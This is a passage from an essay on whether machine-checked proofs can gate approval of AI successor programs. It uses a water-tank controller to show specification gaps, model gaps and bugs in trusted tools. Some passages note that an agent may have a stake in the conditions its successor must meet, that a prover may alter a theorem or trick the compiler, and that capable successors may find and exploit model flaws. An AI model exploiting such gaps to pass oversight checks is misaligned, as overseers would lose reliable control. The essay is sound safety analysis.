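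- People know more about what they want than they can state. They can often judge a particular behaviour without being able to give the general rule. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they did not think to require that a store must store things.
- People find out what they want as they go along. A manager may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.
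- Nobody can examine every situation that might matter. A complete list of those situations would amount to a perfect model of the world.

Replacing people with a stand-in for their judgement doesn't avoid this problem. A stand-in that learns from people's past judgements may agree with all of them and still disagree with people on the next case. One that follows formal rules would have to simulate how a person applies unspoken knowledge and changes their mind.

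They do allow exceptions. An adder for 8-bit numbers must output (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the requirement is complete if that is all anyone wants. Anyone who also cares about the adder's speed or power consumption needs further requirements.

This is a good argument, though not a theorem, and it concerns only what can be certified, since a specification may be complete even if no one can show that it is. "Exactly" is also a stricter standard than a cautious gate needs. To prevent false approvals, the requirements must exclude every unacceptable behaviour, but they may exclude acceptable ones too. For a sorting routine, "same output as before, within the same time" comes close to meeting this standard and excludes few acceptable changes. For a program that runs a waterworks, a condition strict enough to exclude every unacceptable behaviour might also exclude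 nearly every improvement.

Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to keep revising the requirements as they see how the software behaves in use. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues similarly that the mistake with human values is keeping a specification fixed, rather than trying to specify them at all. A proof gate cannot check such revisions by itself, because a new specification is also a modification, and proving it better than the old one would take a third specification to judge both by. That is a good reason for Pesce's rule that people must sign every change.

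### How well can machines write specifications?

If people struggle to write formal conditions, AI systems might do it for them. Two 2026 papers appear to disagree about how well this works.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written formal specification. The agent has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the human one. Over several runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced at least one arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems.

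Dantas and colleagues, by contrast, call specification the bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o translated English task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model specially trained for the task reached 34.2%.

Part of the explanation is that the models are very different. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had no special training for the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model from 2026 that could use Lean's tools as it worked. The tasks differ too. The marking matters at least as much, as Claude's own results show:

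| Claude's specifications | All 161 problems | The 80 problems with a sound human specification |
|---|---|---|
| Arguably valid, first run | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| Proved equivalent to the human version, first run | 36.6% | 72.5% |
| Arguably valid, best of all runs | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Proved equivalent to the human version, best of all runs | 41.6% | 81.3% |

The 24.8% figure counts only specifications equivalent to a reference answer, while the 98.8% figure counts every specification that is a defensible reading of the English. The agents themselves judged what was defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. A strong model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other for the same problems. Still, the score of 72.5% on the sound problems suggests that much of the improvement since GPT-4o is real.

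More worryingly, Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 specifications that people wrote were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 cases the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the tank, that would turn "if demand stays within the pump's capacity, the town gets its water" into "demand stays within the pump's capacity and the town gets its water", which no controller can guarantee. Other specifications were too weak or were based on a misreading of the English.

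These errors cause a stall when they make a specification impossible to meet, and false approvals when they make it too weak. Claude proved 104 programs correct against the human specifications, and 34 of those proofs relied on a flawed specification. Lean accepted them because the proofs were valid.

Even the equivalence test can succeed vacuously. Two specifications pass if exactly the same programs meet each, so they pass whenever no program can meet either one, however different they are. Claude twice passed the test this way.

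For thirteen more problems, the human specification was sound but Claude's never matched it, because the English allowed more than one reading. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 problems it had not yet matched in the second run, it wrote 290 candidates, and only 15 were equivalent to the human version. The most common disagreement was about inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Such disagreements only lower a benchmark score, but in a waterworks the edge cases might include a broken sensor or an empty river.

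Other researchers are now wary of specifications that nobody has checked carefully. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) does not test on CLEVER and several other sets because machines translated their specifications from informal sources, or because some came from public code collections. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) has one agent write statements about a program and another try to prove or refute them. This is a good way to produce hard exercises, but it doesn't establish what anyone wants the program to do.

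None of these experiments asked a model to define a safe modification. Each CLEVER problem is a single function with a short description, and a person can usually tell whether a result is right. An agent writing a condition that its successor must meet has much less to work from, and it may have an interest in the outcome.

### Can anyone specify safety at all?

Some sceptics doubt that there is a right condition to find. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds, who works on formal verification for the company's clients, argues that only a few unusual systems, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of operating systems, have a natural specification. Dodds thinks that for most systems, including web browsers and word processors, there is no precise and coherent specification to write down.

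Dodds's best evidence is PDF, which has an official standard and many working readers. Many real documents break the standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way, because users blame the program when a file won't open. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. After several years' work, Galois had a formal specification that matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what anyone thought they should do. Dodds also asks clients whether a system should allow some behaviour, and they often answer that they haven't thought about it.

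Dodds expects that once AI makes proofs cheap, engineers will quickly verify the compilers and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The first half of that forecast looks plausible. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in a benchmark of verified programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. It is still unclear whether the same holds for customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

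But Dodds means complete specifications of whole systems, which a gate doesn't always need. It could require a new browser to display every page exactly as the old one did, without anyone defining what a browser is. His argument is stronger when the successor is supposed to behave differently, as a better waterworks program would.

*High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a forum post from around 2021, raises the same question about AI safety. It quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah as saying that many people think we will ultimately need to prove theorems about the safety of our AIs. The post distinguishes three futures. We may define safety in a form that a computer can check, we may define it in mathematics or philosophy but find no version that a computer can use, or we may never write down a definition. A proof gate for safety as a whole would work only in the first case.

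The post's author puts the chance that formal verification tools are not a route to preventing an AI catastrophe at between two thirds and three quarters. This is a personal judgement about where to work, not an argument that safety has no definition. The author also concedes that the first two cases may differ only in how good the tools are, and the tools have improved a great deal since the post was written.

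Young offers something closer to a proof. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, treats the truth about what is harmful as a random quantity O and the AI's specification as another, I. The entropy H(O) measures our uncertainty about O in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that whenever H(O) is above zero,

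I(O; I) < H(O),

so the specification always misses something. Young derives this from the fact that harm lies outside the AI, together with the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source.

I don't think these premises are enough. The data processing inequality gives only "at most", and Young's theorem needs "less than". Suppose somebody tosses a coin outside the AI and records the result correctly. The coin is external and its entropy is one bit, but the record contains the whole bit. By definition,

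I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I),

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification. Young's inequality therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish. That is very plausible for harm in general, but false for a question such as whether a simulated tank has overflowed.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, but it is a poor way to judge a gate because it doesn't distinguish approving unsafe modifications from refusing safe ones. Suppose there are four equally likely modifications, two safe and two unsafe. Let O be whether a modification is safe and I be the specification's verdict on it. A specification that accepts only one of the safe modifications scores about 0.31 and never approves an unsafe one. A specification that refuses only one of the unsafe modifications also scores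 about 0.31, but it approves the other unsafe one. A specification that accepts only the two unsafe modifications scores a perfect 1, because we can work out from its verdicts exactly which modifications are safe. So even if every specification of harm must be incomplete, a gate might still approve no harmful successors and only refuse too many good ones.

Young advises limiting what a machine can physically do, including its speed, force and reach, with hardware that works like a circuit breaker. A limit on force is also a specification, but it is far easier to write than "do no harm".

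### What partial specifications can do

The most common reply to the sceptics is also to work on parts of the problem, as *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* recommends at the end. A bank's developers can prove that its password check leaks nothing without verifying the rest of the website, and a city may want a proof that its traffic lights are never all green at once. Dodds's example covers an enormous range of programs. The compiler for the programming language Rust checks that ordinary Rust programs make no memory errors, whatever else they do. He also recommends test cases, which are tiny specifications that are useful straight away.

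A formal condition can help even if nobody proves anything about it. In a reply under *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher who works on testing tools argues that writing safety properties as code makes people think more clearly and lets a computer search for counterexamples. For the water tank, such a search could expose a controller that lets the tank overflow. But it would not flag the controller that never pumps, because that controller meets the written condition.

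*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety specifications from none, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. Engineers already use hand-written rules, but nobody has come close to writing a complete account.

A partial specification can be enough to justify rejecting a successor, but it justifies approving one only if something else covers the dangers it omits. If overflowing the tank is one of a hundred dangers, it still makes sense for a gate to refuse every successor that might overflow it, but a proof that a successor cannot do so leaves the other ninety-nine unchecked. For the fixed controller, a short list of further rules and an engineer who reads them might cover the rest. But if the program will manage the waterworks in ways nobody has foreseen, the engineer would have to know which rules belong on the list.

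## How well does a proof about a model carry over to the real world?

An AI can have a valid proof of the right condition and still approve a program that does harm, because the proof is about a model of the world and the model may be wrong. In the waterworks, a three-second error in the model is enough for this to happen.

### A pump that takes three seconds to stop

The fixed controller reads the water level once a second and switches the pump off above eight metres. The proof that the water stays below nine metres assumed that the pump stops at once. A proposed successor would store more water by letting the pump run until the level passes 8.98 metres. The water rises by at most one centimetre a second, so the same reasoning shows that the level in the model never passes 8.99 metres, just below the tank's nine-metre rim. The proof is valid, so the gate accepts the successor.

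The real pump takes three seconds to run down, and it may deliver water at nearly the full rate until it stops. From 8.99 metres the water can rise by another three centimetres, to 9.02 metres, and spill over the rim. In general,

highest level = T + r × (Δ + d),

where T is the switch-off mark, r the fastest rise, Δ the time between readings and d the time the pump takes to stop. With r at one centimetre a second and Δ at one second, the two controllers compare as follows:

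| Switch-off mark | Highest level if the pump stops at once | Highest level if it takes three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 m | 8.01 m | 8.04 m |
| 8.98 m | 8.99 m | 9.02 m |

The proof for the old controller relied on the same false assumption, but a margin of almost a metre hid the error. Ten years without an overflow would show only that the model was good enough for the old controller, not that it was good enough for a successor that uses up the margin.

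Once somebody has measured the delay, the repair is easy. With d at three seconds, any mark up to 8.96 metres is safe. Engineers who don't trust the measurement can require a proof for every delay from zero to five seconds, which lowers the highest safe mark to 8.94 metres, a loss of two centimetres of storage. But if they are cautious enough to include a pump that never stops in the model, no controller that only sends commands to the pump can be proved safe, and the gate rejects them all until somebody fits a second cut-off.

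### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known proposal for proofs about an AI's effects on the world is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others. It describes a family of designs, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

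Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs. That is enough for a sorting routine. For a pump controller, the verifier can check that the program sends the off command when the water is above eight metres, but it needs a model of the tank to prove that the tank doesn't overflow. The paper's definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

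The certificate can account for doubts about the model, for example by assigning probabilities to several models. Suppose the engineers give a 99% probability to a pump that stops at once and 1% to one that takes three seconds. The successor with the 8.98-metre mark then has up to a 1% chance of an overflow, so a gate that allows at most a 0.1% chance would reject it. A successor with a mark of 8.95 metres is safe under both models, so it passes.

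Sometimes nobody can give sensible probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. The model can then include a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to check every one of them, as with the delays from zero to five seconds. The paper recommends this for human behaviour, since a model of people that was both accurate and readable would itself be close to a general AI. For the waterworks, this might mean proving that the tank is safe for every pattern of demand between zero and some maximum.

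There remains the chance that the model is simply wrong. The paper gives an example in a footnote. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is demanding over a long period. At one step a second, a year has about 31.5 million steps, so 99% confidence for the year requires ε below about one in three billion. With hourly steps, one in 870,000 would be enough.

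The formula suits a model that fails now and then, such as one that omits rare power surges. But a pump that takes three seconds to stop does so every time, so the risk from that error is the same over any period, as with the design flaw that ruins every change. Engineers also have to supply ε from outside the proof. A proof that the risk within the model is one in a million adds little assurance if there is one chance in 100 that the model is badly wrong, because the total risk could then be slightly above 1%.

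The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At the bottom, there is no model, and the assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data. Next comes a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read. Above that are machine-written networks of cause and effect, first with spot checks and then with a full audit by human experts. Higher still are models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The paper places models engineers write by hand in the top two levels, which seems generous, since the model with the instantly stopping pump is wrong even though it's handwritten, short and perfectly clear.

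### Where the British programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would have let an AI's outputs through only with a proof.

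The programme has since changed direction. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now funds tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and the programme ends in late 2027.

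ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is starting with cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million and, as of November 2026, invites proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA had not yet named the winners of an earlier call. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed and others as still active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world.

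Ammann gives urgency and the chance of rapid progress as reasons for starting with cybersecurity. The model gap is also comparatively narrow in that field, because much of a program's environment is other software, which people can read. Ammann mentions water and wastewater operations as a possible later application. Until the programme reaches something like that, its demonstrations will provide little evidence about whether a gate can rely on a model of pipes, rivers and people.

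### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 online essay that strong proofs about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Proofs are about symbols, and Dickson sees no set of symbolic rules for biology or society that is complete enough to prove things from. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance would not fail because of bugs in its code, but they did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

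Dickson's second point is that the most serious dangers involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The third point is that even a perfect simulator needs data on the present state of whatever it simulates. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes.

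This is a strong case against a proof that some new molecule or piece of advice will never hurt anyone, but a weaker one against a gate with a narrow task. A proof about the tank needs the present level, the fastest rise and the longest delay, which can be measured with a sensor and a stopwatch. The framework also accepts a bound on the probability of harm, whereas Dickson mostly attacks the promise of a zero failure rate. One defender of the proposals pointed out that they include modest aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving that doesn't require simulating the human body.

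But narrowing the question shrinks the model gap by widening the specification gap. The waterworks has to supply water that is safe to drink, and nobody can simulate what every chemical does to every resident. Engineers therefore set limits on a list of known contaminants and prove that the water stays within them. The model then has to cover only the chemistry of the water, but the specification leaves out any poison that isn't on the list.

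Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that we already have a complete formal account of everyday physics. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything short of extremes such as black holes and the early universe, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He also made a point like Steinhardt's, that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable.

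The argument from physics helps little with the gate. Even if the laws are complete, we can't work out from them alone how long this pump takes to stop, because that depends on the weight of its rotor and the state of its bearings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself accepts that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because we would also need facts about human cells, which have to come from observation. Another participant in the discussion objected that engineers rarely start from fundamental physics. They use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and take many of the numbers from experiments.

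Designing for proof is a much better idea, and it suits a gate especially well because the gate can reject any successor that isn't built that way. Engineers can also redesign the plant. If they fit an overflow pipe that carries water away faster than the pump can deliver it, the tank can't spill, however long the pump takes to stop. The proof then depends on the pipe being clear instead of on the delay, and that is easier to check.

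Designers have no such control over the rest of the world. One sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a stranger's database server through a series of ordinary requests. The proof would need a description of that server and of everything else the program might reach. Omohundro went on to say the aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, not to prove that a general AI would behave safely. A gate that has to approve a general AI as a successor needs a proof of safe behaviour, which is harder.

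Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this framework only moves the problem, because anyone who receives a proof about a world model still has to be convinced that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what might go wrong.

The talk also warns against treating the numbers inside a computer as exact real numbers, since computers round them. For example, differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics, and its mathematical guarantee holds for exact real numbers. According to the talk (Lean, 2026), an attack by the cryptographer Ilya Mironov broke that protection in real systems by exploiting floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

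Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves the problem, but moving it can help. An engineer can test the claim "the pump stops at once" in a minute, and without the proof, perhaps nobody would have written it down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. But some explicit assumptions can't be tested in advance. For example, nobody can check the claim "demand will never exceed ten points an hour, whatever the new program does" before installing the program.

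A gate also judges every successor by the same model, so a single error can affect a whole series of approvals. Ammann's plan partly addresses this by continuing to check observations against the model while the system runs. If the pump switches off on an ordinary day with the tank at five metres, the model predicts that the level will not rise. If a monitor measures a rise of three centimetres, that shows the model is wrong long before anyone approves the 8.98-metre mark. The gate can then suspend approvals until somebody corrects the model. This works for errors that show up early and harmlessly, but an assumption about how the dam behaves in a once-in-a-century flood may not be tested until the flood comes.

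### How verified software has failed

Software provides the best record of how proofs fail in practice, because engineers have verified some substantial programs and others have tried hard to break them.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a service that runs on several computers and comes with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it with software that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk, and checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, even though these are notoriously difficult.

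Eleven of the bugs involved what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One Verdi server failed when a client's request arrived in several pieces, which networks are allowed to do. Another bug destroyed the old copy of the data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost both. A third appeared when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the verified code ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't cover. These are all model gaps, because the proofs assumed a network, a disk and a memory that behaved better than the real ones.

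Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the service to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think the property belonged in the specification. So even the experts who built and verified the system disagreed with its reviewers about what it should guarantee.

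The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools, which belong to the trusted base. The worst was in a build tool that read the verifier's report only as far as the line that counted errors. That line did not show whether the underlying prover had crashed, so after a crash the tool would accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. A shortage of memory was enough to crash the prover, and a gate built on this tool would then have approved any successor.

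Compilers have had a similar history. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random valid C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

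In CompCert, Yang and colleagues found six bugs that silently produced wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the proved steps and is therefore part of the trusted base. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available. The next tool to process the code rejected it, so the gap did no damage. CompCert's developer later extended the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, tests using about six years of computing time had found no wrong code in the version then under development.

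The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published their assumptions along with their proof. The first version of the proof, from 2009, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some handwritten assembly code were correct. A later proof about the compiled machine code removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The hardware must still be assumed correct, but in many memory chips a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows by repeatedly reading certain rows, and a proof about the kernel's code does not rule this out. Even so, Ammann reports that seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

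The same pattern has appeared in AI-written software. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher set an AI agent to break a copy of the program with the theorems removed. The agent ran almost 106 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code.

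It did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had specified or verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can hold and starts again from zero, so the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes and then lets the program write far more. The first fault came from a missing specification and the second from an error in the trusted base. The theorem about compressing and decompressing could not have ruled out either, because it covers only data that the program itself compressed, not files made by an attacker.

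Proof checkers have needed repairs too. When a bug in Lean's kernel let through the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it as well (Openwall, 2026), so running two checkers may not catch such errors. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another Lean bug, which made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

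The tests of the distributed systems, CompCert and lean-zip found 26 faults, excluding Lean's own bugs and some crashes of CompCert. Of these, 13 were in the model, ten in the trusted base and three in the specification. These proportions don't show the relative importance of the three, because random testing is good at finding crashes and wrong outputs but can't detect when a program does exactly what a bad specification requires. Fonseca and colleagues also warn that they studied only three research prototypes and concentrated on the code and the specifications, so they may have missed faults in other parts of the trusted base. All these programs ran in environments that people had built and documented. Model gaps may well be more common in a natural environment, such as a river, that has no such documentation.

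In these samples, testers found few or no faults in what the proofs covered and many just outside it. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs, while the verified systems had none. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Nobody has tested a verified program that searches for a better version of itself. People had to look for the faults in these systems, but a capable successor might come across such a fault by itself and make use of it.

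### What changes when the successor is more capable

A better planner is more likely to come across the model's mistakes, such as the weak pipe missing from the description of the waterworks. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible pump schedules is dangerous, but the model rates it as safe and the cheapest of all. A program that examines ten schedules at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A successor that examines all 1,000 always finds and chooses it, because it looks best.

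The successor may also create conditions that the model never covered. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that using powerful AI is likely to create new situations, and that designers should assume it will. It gives the example of self-driving cars, for which a million safe miles are good evidence about the next million only if other drivers keep driving as before. Those drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to the cars. At the waterworks, engineers might have measured demand for 20 years and never seen it exceed ten points an hour. The new program then offers cheap water at two in the morning. Thousands of households set their washing machines and garden sprinklers for that hour, and demand rises to 15. The engineers' measurements were accurate, but they only covered how the town used water under the old program.

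A cautious gate can restrict the successor to situations that the model covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests something similar for proofs from physics, where the specification would also forbid the system to leave the range in which the theory is known to be accurate. For the waterworks, the rule might be that pumps, valves and prices stay within the limits of the past 20 years. This rule is sensible for a pump, but for a program meant to find better ways to run the waterworks, it rules out many of the improvements that people wanted.

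A more capable successor may also find a better model than its parent's, but the specification is written in the terms of the old one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. An "ontology" is the set of things that exist according to a model. If an agent's goal refers to things in its old model, the new model may not contain them, or may contain several things that the goal could refer to.

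In the old model, the state of the water tank is a single number h, the water level, and the specification is that h never exceeds nine metres. The successor's model gives the depth at 1,000 points, because water sloshes when a large pump starts. "Level" could now mean the average depth, the greatest depth, or the depth at the sensor. If the average is 8.9 metres and a wave reaches 9.1 metres at the wall, the tank meets the specification under the first meaning but violates it under the second. Under the third, the result depends on where the sensor is mounted.

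De Blanc proposed looking for a mapping between the states of the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible, then using it to translate the goal. In the tank, this would probably give h the wrong meaning. The old model calculates the level from the water that flows in and out. The average depth follows exactly that calculation, while the greatest depth also depends on the waves, so the average is the closest match for h. A gate that translated the specification this way would approve a successor that sends waves over the rim, even though every step of the proof would be valid.

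The right translation depends on why people wrote the rule. They wanted to keep water off the floor, so the rule should apply to the greatest depth at the wall. Neither model contains that reason. Keeping the old model doesn't avoid the problem, because the gate then can't account for the waves at all. It also can't approve improvements that only the new model can justify, such as starting the pumps gently enough to use the last few centimetres.

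A cautious policy is to require a proof under every plausible translation, so that the average depth, the greatest depth and the sensor reading must all stay below nine metres. This prevents the mistake in the tank and is easy to apply there. It is harder to apply when the old terms are vaguer. A rule that the program must not "interfere with the river" might refer to the flow, the temperature, the fish or the legal rights of a farm downstream, and a successor with a detailed model of the river could list hundreds of interpretations. Some will conflict, so no plan will satisfy them all, and somebody will have to decide which ones the rule was meant to include.

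## Would the gate stop earlier because no proof can be found?

Suppose the waterworks has settled the other difficulties for one requirement, that the water stay below nine metres. Everyone agrees on the requirement, engineers have measured the tank and the pump, and the successor doesn't act on proofs, so self-trust is not an issue. The gate still requires a proof that the successor will keep the water below that level. If nobody can produce one, the gate rejects the successor, even if it is safe.

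### How well machines find proofs

For decades, finding proofs looked like the weakest part of the proposal, because machine-checked proofs took experts years of tedious work, but AI has changed that. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof also solved 56% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate competition. Hilbert, an open-source prover, solves about 70% of the same set when it gets 1,840 tries at each problem. Program verification has advanced just as fast. In 2026, AI agents solved the whole VeriContest benchmark.

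The prover that Requena and colleagues built uses a simple method. A general language model writes a proof, Lean tries to compile it, and the model uses any error messages to try again. The model also keeps notes on what it has learned. In tests on 100 PutnamBench problems with Claude Opus 4.5, the error messages helped most, and without them extra attempts rarely solved a hard problem. A second model checks that the prover hasn't altered the theorem or tricked the compiler, and a gate would need this check too.

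As recently as 2025, this kind of work needed close supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher used Anthropic's Claude Code to formalise a 2009 paper on concurrent programs. The agent got about halfway, writing some 2,500 lines of Lean, but the researcher thought working by hand would probably have been quicker. The worst mistakes were conceptual and produced no error message. Given the progress since then, an objection to proof gates shouldn't depend on machines being bad at finding proofs.

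### Why a trained network is different

A competition problem has a proof that somebody already knows. A programmer who writes a pump rule usually has a reason to think it works, and the proof spells that reason out. "Switch off above eight metres" is the crucial line in both the program and its proof. A network that has learned to run the pump has no such line. Training selected its weights because they scored well on examples, without requiring an argument for why they would do well in other cases.

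A proof may still exist. A computer can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle we could run the network on all of them. But 100 sensors, each with 1,000 possible readings, give 10³⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to run one by one, so a usable proof has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

One common kind of artificial neuron, the ReLU, computes

output = max(0, weighted sum of its inputs + a constant).

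Each neuron in the network is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that follows a linear formula. If we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but finding out which ones takes work.

Verifiers calculate bounds to avoid listing the cases, but the bounds tend to be loose. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same reading x, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range can show only that the result lies between −1 and 1. If every layer doubles the width of the range like this, twenty layers multiply it by about a million, which makes the bound useless.

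The verifier can tighten a bound by splitting the problem. If it treats readings below and above 0.5 separately, the range in the example shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. Halving every input's range gives 32 smaller problems for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour picture with 3,072 inputs. The best tools track linear relations between neurons, which would solve the subtraction example at once. They also split on whether selected neurons are on or off, but they can still run out of time.

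### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition that measures the state of the art. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, so AI is also speeding up work on the verifiers.

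The problems vary a great deal in size and purpose:

| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within its limits from every permitted state |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice is right across given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
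| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels don't change the label |

Many of the problems concern local robustness. For a picture x with label c, the verifier must show that

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network gives x′ the label c.

Such a proof covers only one picture and others nearly identical to it. The transformers share their basic design with large language models, but they have only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. The sentence filter uses a language model to turn each sentence into numbers, but the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

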